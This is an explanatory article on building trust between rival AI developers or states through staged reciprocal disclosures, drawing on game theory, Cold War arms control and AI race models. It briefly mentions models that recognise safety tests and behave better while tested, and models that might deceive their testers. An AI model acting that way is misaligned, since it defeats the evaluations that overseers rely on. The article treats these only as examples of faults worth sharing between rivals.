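# Building trust between AI rivals by exchanging information step by step

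## What a staged exchange of information is

A staged exchange of information is a series of reciprocal disclosures between two parties that do not trust each other. One side reveals something small, the other checks it and reveals something of similar value in return, and they move on to more sensitive information only as long as both keep reciprocating. The parties can be states, or companies such as frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. The idea long predates modern AI and comes from bargaining theory, the mathematics of repeated games and Cold War arms control.

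Rivals need something like a staged exchange of information when they share an interest that neither can act on alone. Two companies may both want to know which safety tests fail, and two governments may both want warning of an accident that could look like an attack. But whoever shares first gives away useful information and may get nothing back. Companies can sometimes cover that risk with a contract, but rival states usually have nobody to enforce one.

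### The basic cycle

Suppose rival companies A and B use the same safety test, and A finds that models can recognise the test and behave better while it runs. A makes one disclosure by sending B a description of this fault and the inputs that expose it. Verification, meaning a check by means that the receiver trusts, takes B very little effort here, because B can run the inputs the same afternoon and see whether A's account is right. B then decides what to send back.

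A's next step depends on how B responds. If B returns a finding of its own that holds up, A can send something it would lose more by sharing if B gave nothing back, such as test results from an unreleased model. If B's answer is late, contains little, or can't be checked, A can send another item like the first. If B sends nothing, A can stop, having lost the value of one finding and learned that B did not reciprocate.

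The stake of a step is how much a side gains if the other side reciprocates and loses if it does not. The method depends on keeping the stake low while the parties know little about each other. Ensuring that they exchange information of similar worth is hard, because a finding that took A a week may save B three months, and B has good reason to understate how useful it was.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

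Game theorists distinguish two games by whether B would still want to cheat if it were certain that A would share. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by withholding, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both shared than if neither did. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side wants to share if it expects the other to, and withholds only for fear of being the only one to share.

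A general test for a single round comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who worked at the AI company OpenAI. Let *p* be the probability that one side assigns to the other's cooperating. Let *a* be its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if neither cooperates. Cooperating makes sense when

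*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each side has more reason to cooperate when it trusts the other more, when the shared gain is larger, when it risks less by cooperating alone, when cheating brings a smaller reward, and when the outcome is worse if everyone cheats. For Askell and colleagues, cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while a rival does the same, and the companies still compete over everything else.

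States may face a similar choice over superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build it would be a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions give states reasons not to race. An advantage that large would give a rival reason to attack the project, or steal from it, before it is finished. A system that powerful would probably come from a very fast jump in capability, when control is hardest. The few people who commanded it could also overthrow their own government. A state that understands these risks would rather hold back if it believes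 its rival will too.

Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. By the test above, restraint is then the better choice if a state thinks the chance of its rival holding back, *p*, is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they think that verification could be far from perfect and still reassure two parties that already prefer restraint.

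The result depends heavily on the numbers, however. In another passage, Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of a system it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint, far above the earlier 11 percent. A government confident of both winning the race and controlling the result is not in a trust dilemma, because it would most prefer to race alone. Katzke and Futerman assume, without trying to show it, that states are better informed than this.

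If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, evidence of good intentions is not enough to secure cooperation, because a side that knows its rival will share does best by taking the information and giving nothing. For cooperation to hold, a cheater must lose access to later steps that are worth more than the gain from cheating, and the victim must notice the cheating in time to stop sharing. It seems wise to design for this harder case, since an exchange that works in it will also work in a trust dilemma.

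### When tit-for-tat holds

In a step with stake *s*, each side gains *s* if both share, and both get 0 if neither does. If only one shares, it loses 2*s* and the other gains 1.5*s*. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real exchange, but they make the step a prisoner's dilemma. In an isolated step, trust is not enough to make sharing the better choice, because even a side that is certain the other will share gains 1.5*s* by withholding and only *s* by sharing.

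The step can be repeated. The continuation probability, *w*, is the chance that another step follows the current one, so the expected number of steps, including the current one, is 1/(1 − *w*). A player following tit-for-tat shares at the first step and then does whatever the other side did in the previous step. If both players follow it, they share every time, and each expects a total of *s*/(1 − *w*).

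A player facing tit-for-tat has two ways of cheating to consider:

- **Withhold for good.** It takes 1.5*s* at once and nothing afterwards, since the other side stops sharing too. Steady sharing is at least as good when 1/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1.5, that is, when *w* ≥ 1/3.
- **Withhold once, then make amends** by sharing while the other side retaliates. Over those two steps it expects 1.5*s* − 2*ws*, where steady sharing would bring *s* + *ws*. Steady sharing is at least as good when *w* ≥ 1/6.

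Therefore, if the continuation probability is at least 1/3, a self-interested player gains nothing by abandoning tit-for-tat while the other keeps to it. At a probability of 1/3, an exchange lasts one and a half steps on average.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who made tit-for-tat famous, gave 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 0 for cooperating alone and 1 each for mutual defection. With these payoffs, permanent defection stops beating cooperation at *w* = 1/2, but cheating once and then making amends beats it until *w* reaches 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. Making amends loses little in Axelrod's game because the lone cooperator scores only one point less than under mutual defection. The loss is much larger when an unanswered disclosure sets the discloser back by twice the stake.

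| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step with stake *s* | *s* | −2*s* | 1.5*s* | 0 |
| Axelrod's game | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Race in Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Around 1980, Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with 14 entries in the first and 62 in the second. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program in the field and won both times. It can at best draw with any single opponent, but it earned the most total points because it settled into long runs of cooperation with any program that would cooperate, while more aggressive entries did badly against each other. It would have come last if all the other programs had always defected.

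Permanent withholding is as stable as tit-for-tat, because sharing with a rival that never shares loses 2*s* each time. Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each side is willing to follow tit-for-tat if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose the rival either plays tit-for-tat or always withholds. At *w* = 1/2, sharing first beats withholding only if the chance of tit-for-tat is at least 80 percent. At *w* = 0.9, when the relationship is likely to last longer, the figure drops to 19 percent, which makes a first disclosure much easier to justify.

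AI companies may not have that prospect. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. A company that expects to be far ahead of its rivals in six months will have little use for what they send after that, so its *w* may fall below 1/3 even if the exchange has been friendly so far.

The calculation also relies on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that each side immediately and correctly sees what the other did, but a single misread step can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other. The second is that every step has the same stake, which is why *s* cancels. The third is that neither side knows which step is the last. If both know, neither has a selfish reason to share at that step, so neither has one at the step before, and so on back to the first step.

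### Schelling's small steps

The advice to proceed in small steps is older than the tournaments. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever is due to pay second is tempted not to, and because both can foresee this, they may never agree. Schelling suggests dividing the gift into small contributions, so that "each can try the other's good faith for a small price." With a hundred instalments of $10,000, neither party has more than $10,000 at risk at a time.

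Dividing a large transaction into a series of small ones gives each side a reason to protect its reputation at every step but the last. Strictly selfish and far-sighted players who know which step is last would still refuse to cooperate. They would expect cheating at the last step, so they would have no reason to cooperate at the one before it, and so on back to the first. Schelling's example does not escape this argument, but the division does limit how much either side can lose if the other cheats. That may be enough for two rivals to begin when neither is sure how calculating the other is.

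Schelling also recommends that two parties look for minor issues to settle as practice before they negotiate a major one, so that each can show that it understands the value of good faith and knows that the other does too. Proposing a deal can make a party look desperate for one, which weakens its position, but the proposal looks less desperate if the two have compromised before. In a footnote, Schelling warns that adversaries who settle every minor dispute, or who tie the minor ones to the major one, may have nothing left to practise on when they reach the major issue.

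### Osgood's GRIT

Schelling's parties have at least agreed to deal with each other. The psychologist Charles Osgood was concerned with the stage before that, when each superpower was waiting for the other to make a concession. In 1962 he proposed that one side simply begin. He called the scheme GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, gives six of his rules. In shortened form, the initiatives must:

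1. carry a degree of risk that rises or falls with the response they get;
2. vary in kind and place, taking in scientific, cultural, economic and legal matters as well as weapons;
3. come at times and in areas that the opponent cannot predict before the announcement;
4. express a sincere intention to reduce tension, since both allies and enemies will soon see through a pretence;
5. follow a public announcement, which presents them as part of a deliberate policy and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form;
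6. continue for a considerable time, whether or not the opponent responds at once and whatever else goes wrong in the meantime.

The last two rules mark the main difference from tit-for-tat. Both methods open with a cooperative move, but tit-for-tat withdraws cooperation after a single refusal and involves no explanation. Under GRIT, one side announces what it is doing and why, and continues for a while even without an answer. This suits a rival who suspects a trick, or whose government needs months to agree on a reply. The initiator also stands to lose more. With the payoffs above, three unanswered disclosures lose 6*s*, which takes six answered ones to recover. The first rule limits the loss by having the initiator persist at a low level and raise the risk only after the other side has responded.

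Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger the country that takes them, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These two requirements are hard to meet together. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) lean towards the second. They looked at three American and Soviet initiatives, a small sample by their own account, and concluded that the other side is more likely to respond when the opening move involves a real sacrifice and is difficult to reverse, and when both sides have reached a similar stage in modernising their weapons. To build trust, they also suggest raising the initiative privately first, so that the other side does not dismiss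 it as propaganda. This is hard to reconcile with Osgood's preference for surprise.

Information is an unusual thing to use for such a move because nobody can take it back. A government can resume nuclear tests or return troops to a border, but it cannot make a rival forget a test result. A disclosure therefore always meets the demand for an irreversible move and cannot meet the demand for a reversible one. The side that goes first can protect itself only by choosing to disclose a secret it can bear to give up.

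The most serious objection to GRIT is that nothing in it ensures that a party which behaved well over small matters will do so over large ones, and the temptation to behave badly grows with every round. Sarah Bidgood attributes this point to the scholar Nicholas Wheeler in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), a defence of the approach. An exploiter, a party that cooperates only until it can gain more by betrayal, would cooperate fully in the early steps. Osgood seems to have taken this kind of worry seriously. By 1980 he had ten criteria, and Bidgood notes that they put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator against defection. A string of honest answers is still some evidence about a rival, and it is better evidence if the rival could already have gained by cheating at those steps. But it is weak evidence of what the rival would do with ten times as much at stake.

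### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Many of the modest steps that such an exchange could use are what governments call confidence-building measures. Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding measures that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of lowering tension and the risk of accidental escalation. Examples include hotlines and notice of missile tests. Arms control goes further by limiting what the parties may build, keep or use, whereas a country that announces every army exercise can still double the size of its army. Arms control also normally needs some way of verifying that the parties comply.

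The idea has now come up for AI because the leading developers, and the United States and China, are competing over systems whose failures could hurt all of them, and each can see only part of what the others are doing. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan argues that the talks and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, since they don't restrain either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement.

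A staged exchange can use such measures as its early steps, but it requires more than they usually do. The receiver must be able to check each disclosure, and the next disclosure depends on the reply. A hotline need not meet either condition. Two governments can keep one open for years without learning whether the other would tell the truth on it. A staged exchange also need not end in arms control. Two companies could trade findings about faulty safety tests indefinitely, each moving up a level when the other does, without agreeing to limit what they build.

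## Deciding whether sharing would calm the race or speed it up

The calculations so far include what each side gains from a disclosure and what it loses if the other side gives nothing back. When two rivals are racing to build the same dangerous technology, a disclosure can also make either side more or less careful, because it shows the receiver how far ahead or behind it is. A company could share in good faith, get a full and honest answer, and still end up in a more dangerous race. Several formal models show when this can happen. Their results differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how a race is won.

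### When rivals learn how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the resulting disaster harms everyone.

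A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *η*. Here *η* is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing on a scale from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each knows only its own; or all of them know everyone's. They found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give formulas for two competitors. By these formulas, if enmity is 0.8 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 27 percent when each knows only its own, and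 35 percent when both know both.

The averages combine very different results for close and distant rivals. When both capabilities are known, the leader has to worry that the rival will overtake it by cutting safety. If the leader's safety is *s*, the rival can win only if its own safety is below *s* minus the gap in capability, so winning is worth less than that amount to the rival. Losing is worth (1 − *η*)*s*. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most the gap divided by *η*, and the leader chooses that maximum, or full safety if the maximum exceeds 1. When each side knows only its own capability, the leader's safety is its capability divided by 1 + *η*, regardless of the rival's capability.

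Company A now has a capability of 1, and enmity stays at 0.8. A gives B a verified score of its capability, and B responds with its own. A's disclosure is the same in both columns below.

| | B far behind (capability 0.1) | B close behind (capability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's safety before the exchange | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A's safety after the exchange | 1 | 0.25 |
| Risk of disaster before | 44% | 44% |
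| Risk of disaster after | 0% | 75% |

If B is far behind, it could win only by cutting its safety below 0.1, which would make winning worth less than 0.1. Losing to a fully safe A is worth 0.2, so B does not try to overtake and A can take every precaution. If B is close and A keeps its safety at 0.56, B could win with a safety just under 0.36, which is worth far more to B than the 0.11 it would get by losing. A foresees this and cuts its own safety to 0.25, where B would no longer gain by overtaking. Much of the extra danger therefore comes from A, which took more care when it did not know how close B was.

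In this example, the exchange lowers the risk only if B's capability is below about 56 percent of A's. With an enmity of 0.2, the limit rises to 83 percent, because a rival that can accept losing is less of a threat. The percentages mean little outside the model, since nobody can measure a real company's capability on this scale. But the pattern gives two hostile developers with nearly equal models good reason to be careful about exchanging exact measures of progress.

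All this assumes that the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption. Their players are two states building a military technology, with the same choice between safety and performance, but luck now affects who wins. If the states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at *m* = 6 a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. In their main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, it is safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities. This is because a state gains little by cutting safety when luck may decide the race, and two rivals who know they are close respond to this more strongly than states that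 cannot see each other's position. The race is at least as safe when neither side knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own, though no real developer can choose that.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and secrecy and spending had increased sharply. If AI follows the same pattern, some kinds of disclosure that are harmless early in the race could become dangerous near the end, and rivals would need to stop making them.

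The other historical cases give the model some support, but they were chosen to illustrate it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. A truthful, checkable account might have slowed the American programme, but Khrushchev wanted to look strong and had no reason to give one. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a genuine demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the Space Race. But Sputnik also showed that Soviet rockets might reach American cities, which would have alarmed the US government whatever the gap in satellites.

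Even the calming effect of a wide gap is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind an opponent it fears may decide that only a reckless attempt to catch up can save it.

### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

Unlike a score, which only shows a rival where it stands, a technical discovery can help it advance, so sharing one changes the incentives differently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then gain a lead by racing, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustration with three labs, a common rule on research lengthens the period of fastest AI progress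 from 18 months to 69. The result requires every lab to publish all its findings immediately, whereas two rivals who start with one small disclosure can each still keep their best discovery to themselves.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a more limited bargain between a leading state and a lagging one. Both know the size of the gap. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring a continuing benefit. One discovery will be transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a large, lasting benefit and the other a lasting loss. Neither state knows in advance how far away that discovery is. At the end of each period, the leader can share as much of its extra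 knowledge as it likes.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap therefore stays the same until the leader reaches transformative AI, which it keeps for itself. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing permanently. The leader is certain to get there first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested.

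Whether the leader and the laggard would both accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. Stafford and Trager work through a case in which a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of catching up. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to share nothing, because it will probably win anyway. Only at a gap of two do both want the bargain. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If those discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will give up without racing. If they are worth a great deal, there is no gap at which both want the bargain.

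Oddly, the bargain may work only when the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's loss from 4 to 1 in the same case, and changed nothing else, the leader refused to share at any gap. It had been willing to give something up for certainty only because losing was so bad. This doesn't make high stakes desirable, but fear of losing can sometimes give a leader a reason to share.

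Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail, even though it seems simpler than giving it technology. The gap keeps growing while the laggard does no research, and at some point the leader can stop paying without fear of a challenge. The laggard foresees this and races while it still can. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats. Sharing technology has this advantage only in some races, because for some parameter values in the model only payments work.

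The bargain can survive some secrecy. A laggard might research in secret while still collecting the leader's discoveries, but it gains little if transformative AI is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or very harmful. When the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead share one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement is fragile because a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

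Stafford and Trager give the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a real example. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and gained a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers' early draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Many other states refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states for nothing in return, including some that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within ten years. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. Some studies also link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater likelihood that the recipient pursues weapons, which weakens the case for offering related technology in exchange for restraint.

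The difficulty seems worse in AI. The ordinary discoveries in Stafford and Trager's model are, in this case, steps towards transformative AI, so each one the leader shares brings the laggard closer to building what it has promised not to build. The bargain also requires both sides to agree on who is behind and by how much. If two governments each expect to win, neither will accept the role of laggard. The model's point about the leader applies to AI more easily. A leader becomes less willing to share as its lead grows, so it needs some reason to fear being overtaken.

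Stafford and Trager also explain why they worry less about information than Armstrong and colleagues do. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, the harm arises because teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and because the model assumes that doing slightly more wins the whole prize. Stafford and Trager wrote in 2022 that neither condition holds while nobody knows what transformative AI requires, but it would be risky to assume that developers will remain so unsure.

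### Why a true warning may not slow anyone down

Sharing a warning looks safer than sharing progress, since both sides want to avoid a disaster, but the receiver may not believe the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing labs, each with a private system that gives it evidence of coming risks. Each lab decides whether to undertake a safety project, which takes resources away from the race, and whether to disclose its evidence to the other lab.

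Suppose one lab warns a rival that the next generation of models could deceive the people who test them. If the warning persuades the rival to stop and work on safety, the sender gains ground in the race. Because the rival knows that a manipulative lab would send the same warning as an honest one, it will suspect the sender of exaggerating the danger, even if the warning is true.

Senders can increase distrust by trying to be persuasive. A lab that runs fifty tests and sends only the three most alarming results has not lied, but a receiver that expects selective reporting will discount both those results and the next warning. The lab would do better to send all fifty results, including the reassuring ones. This also matters in a staged exchange, because the value of later disclosures depends on whether the receiver trusted the earlier ones.

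Belief alone is still not enough because of the hysteresis trap in the 2026 model, in which labs keep racing after seeing evidence that should have stopped them. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Suppose either lab would begin the safety project at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it had no rival, but waits until the risk reaches 40 percent because it fears losing its position. If both systems then show a 25 percent risk, neither lab acts, though each would have done so if it had no rival. Exchanging the two readings does not help if each lab still expects to lose ground by moving first. The labs would need to lower their thresholds together, for example by agreeing in advance on a result at which both start the project.

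*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a limited disaster that serves as a "warning shot" may not change the thresholds. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, the participants may raise their estimate of the danger and still feel the same pressure to deploy first. To change the thresholds, a warning shot would have to lead to something that alters the participants' rewards, such as legal liability for the harm they do.

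In the ICML model, a warning is most credible when the receiver is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. Such a rival will soon be able to run the same test on its own system and find out if the sender exaggerated, whereas a lab two years behind has no comparable system and must take the sender's word. This complicates the choice of partner, because a sign of progress is also most likely to provoke a rival close enough to check the warning.

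*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows that a warning can lead a rival to speed up even when nobody doubts it. In the paper's scenario, one lab privately knows whether it has proof of a dangerous capability and whether its research is at an advanced stage. If it has proof, it can publish it so that defenders can fix the weakness. A second lab sees only the warning and decides whether to speed up. Proof of danger makes speeding up less attractive, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that the first lab has a valuable lead. Advanced labs expect this response and stay silent more often.

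In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of the warnings, but warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident. If the reward for publishing is large enough, more labs publish, but the rival speeds up every time and the risk is higher than if nobody had warned. Adding a confidential channel to some of the defenders, alongside public warnings, cuts how often the rival speeds up from 61 percent to 8 percent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

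Ding also finds that warnings always lower the risk if the sender's only benefit is avoiding a shared accident. A lab that accepts the expense and extra competition of warning its rival must think the protection is worth more. Publicity or subsidies weaken this reassurance, since the lab may be giving the warning to get them. These findings all depend on the rival being able to catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, much as in the table above.

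A recent case shows how easily the motives get mixed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix them. The chief executive of its rival OpenAI later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that we cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But the announcement combined a warning with evidence of the model's capabilities, and a sender that wants to calm its rivals should separate the two as far as it can.

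### The transparency-security trade-off

The receiver of a disclosure may also use it against the discloser. This is the central problem in Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They begin by asking why formal limits on weapons have been rare, when two states in an arms race could often save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons on each side.

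Coe and Vaynman argue that the monitoring needed to enforce arms limits can prevent states from agreeing to them. Each state wants to see enough of the other's forces to catch it cheating, but information that detailed would also help a rival compete or attack. An inspector who can count missiles, for example, may also learn where they are, how they work and what would destroy them. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an agreement must reveal enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but not so much that the inspected state would be less secure than without any agreement. If the minimum transparency needed is higher than the maximum that is safe, no agreement is possible, even between two states that both want one and would keep to it.

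The evidence comes from Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, inspectors needed access to sensitive military and security sites to confirm that the government had given up its banned weapons. The same access could help the United States plan an attack, so Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not it still had the weapons. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A rival's refusal to match a disclosure with one of its own is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith when doing so would expose something it needs for its defence.

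The trade-off is sometimes mild. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, and each country was safer if the other's bombs could not go off without permission.

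AI safety research is often harder to separate from other AI research. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance. Cooperation could also help the rival catch up, or reveal national-security information through tests for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities. Someone could hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together. These harms can occur even if both sides race as carefully as before, so a disclosure that passes the tests in the race models may still be a mistake.

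Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verifying a promise not to build superintelligence. They argue that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has historically succeeded under those conditions. Their argument may hold for a secret government programme, but it is less convincing for companies that train their most advanced models and run their commercial services on the same kinds of chips, because an inspector looking for a forbidden project would also find a lot of ordinary commercial activity.

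The early steps of a staged exchange can avoid the worst of the problem because they don't have to prove that anything is absent. A company can show that a safety test is faulty by sending only the inputs that expose the fault, whereas showing that it has no secret model would require opening its data centres and records. The trade-off becomes more severe if the rivals later agree on limits and want to know that nothing is hidden, although some technical methods can let them check more while revealing less.

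### A test before the first disclosure

A developer or government considering a disclosure can put the conditions together as follows. The last column matters most in practice, because a sender can only guess at several of the conditions that decide the outcome.

| Condition | Disclosure should help if | Disclosure should harm if | Can the sender tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the item reveals | It shows a danger or fault that affects both sides | It shows the sender's progress, or how to match it | Usually, though a warning may hint at progress |
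| Checking | The receiver can reproduce the result on its own systems | The receiver must trust a selection made by the sender | Fairly well |
| Security | The proof exposes little else | The proof requires access to secrets or weak points | Fairly well, for its own secrets |
| The gap | The rival is too far behind to gain by cutting safety | The rival could overtake by cutting safety | Poorly, since both may have unreleased systems |
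| How the race is won | Luck matters, or several participants can do well | A small lead takes nearly everything | Poorly, and the answer may change with time |
| Enmity | The rival could accept the sender's winning safely | The rival thinks losing is almost as bad as a disaster | Poorly, since the rival may hide its real view |

A sender that is unsure about the last three rows should assume that the rival is close, hostile and racing for a prize that a small lead would win. Even then, it would usually be worth telling the rival about a fault in a safety test that both companies use, because fixing it helps both and the fault reveals little about who is ahead. The sender should hold back an exact score from an unreleased model until it has better evidence of the gap, or until the two sides have agreed what each will do once they know the score.

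## Choosing what to share and in what order

A developer or government starting an exchange could disclose anything from a duty officer's phone number to the methods that make its models better than its rivals'. Sharing the least sensitive items first is safer, but a rival may learn almost nothing from them. The sender therefore also has to consider how much each item reassures the rival, whether the rival can check it, and how long it stays useful.

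### A ranking of possible disclosures

The table ranks nine kinds of disclosure from least to most sensitive. An incident notice reports that a system has failed or that someone has misused it. Safety procedures are a developer's rules for when to test, delay or withdraw a model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques that make models more capable or cheaper to train. The scores, from 1 (very little) to 5 (very much), are rough judgements about two close rivals, not measurements.

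| Disclosure | Reassures the receiver | Helps a rival compete or attack | Easy to check | Goes out of date quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Incident notices | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Safety procedures | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation methods | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Data-centre locations and chip counts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
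| Records of training runs | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to internal models | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Algorithmic secrets | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

Reassurance mostly rises with sensitivity, but it drops in the last row. A rival that receives one secret technique learns that the sender was willing to lose something valuable, but still doesn't know what the sender is building or how carefully. Data-centre locations and chip counts are moderately reassuring, fairly easy to check, and reveal little sensitive information, so they are probably the best choice for the first substantive step.

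The last column matters for two reasons. A sender can wait until an item has lost most of its competitive value before disclosing it, which works well for records of old training runs. Information that goes out of date also has to be renewed, so each side has something to withhold if the other stops answering. For example, a government that sends a capability update every three months can withhold the next one, but it cannot take back the locations of its data centres once it has disclosed them.

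### Why safety information can help a rival

Sharing safety information can be harmful, even though it looks like a natural place to start. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts could do harm. A participant might spread knowledge that helps others build more dangerous systems, or might accidentally reveal what their own country's systems can do.

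Bucknall and colleagues weigh the risks described earlier, such as helping a rival catch up, for verification research, shared procedures, shared infrastructure and evaluation methods. They judge the first two to be easier for rivals than the last two, though they do not advise against any of the four.

Evaluations are difficult to share because testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model to learn how dangerous it could be, and the techniques for doing this can also improve products. Telling a language model to think step by step, for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their models. A test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build that skill a way to measure progress. Estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks may require details of those networks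 that no government would show a rival.

The score of 2 for evaluation methods therefore applies only to some of them. It fits tests for false or biased answers, and reports of faults in tests that both sides already use. Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control models than in evaluating the models themselves. Methods for drawing out a model's best performance at hacking or weapons design would score at least 4, so a sender should keep them out of the early steps.

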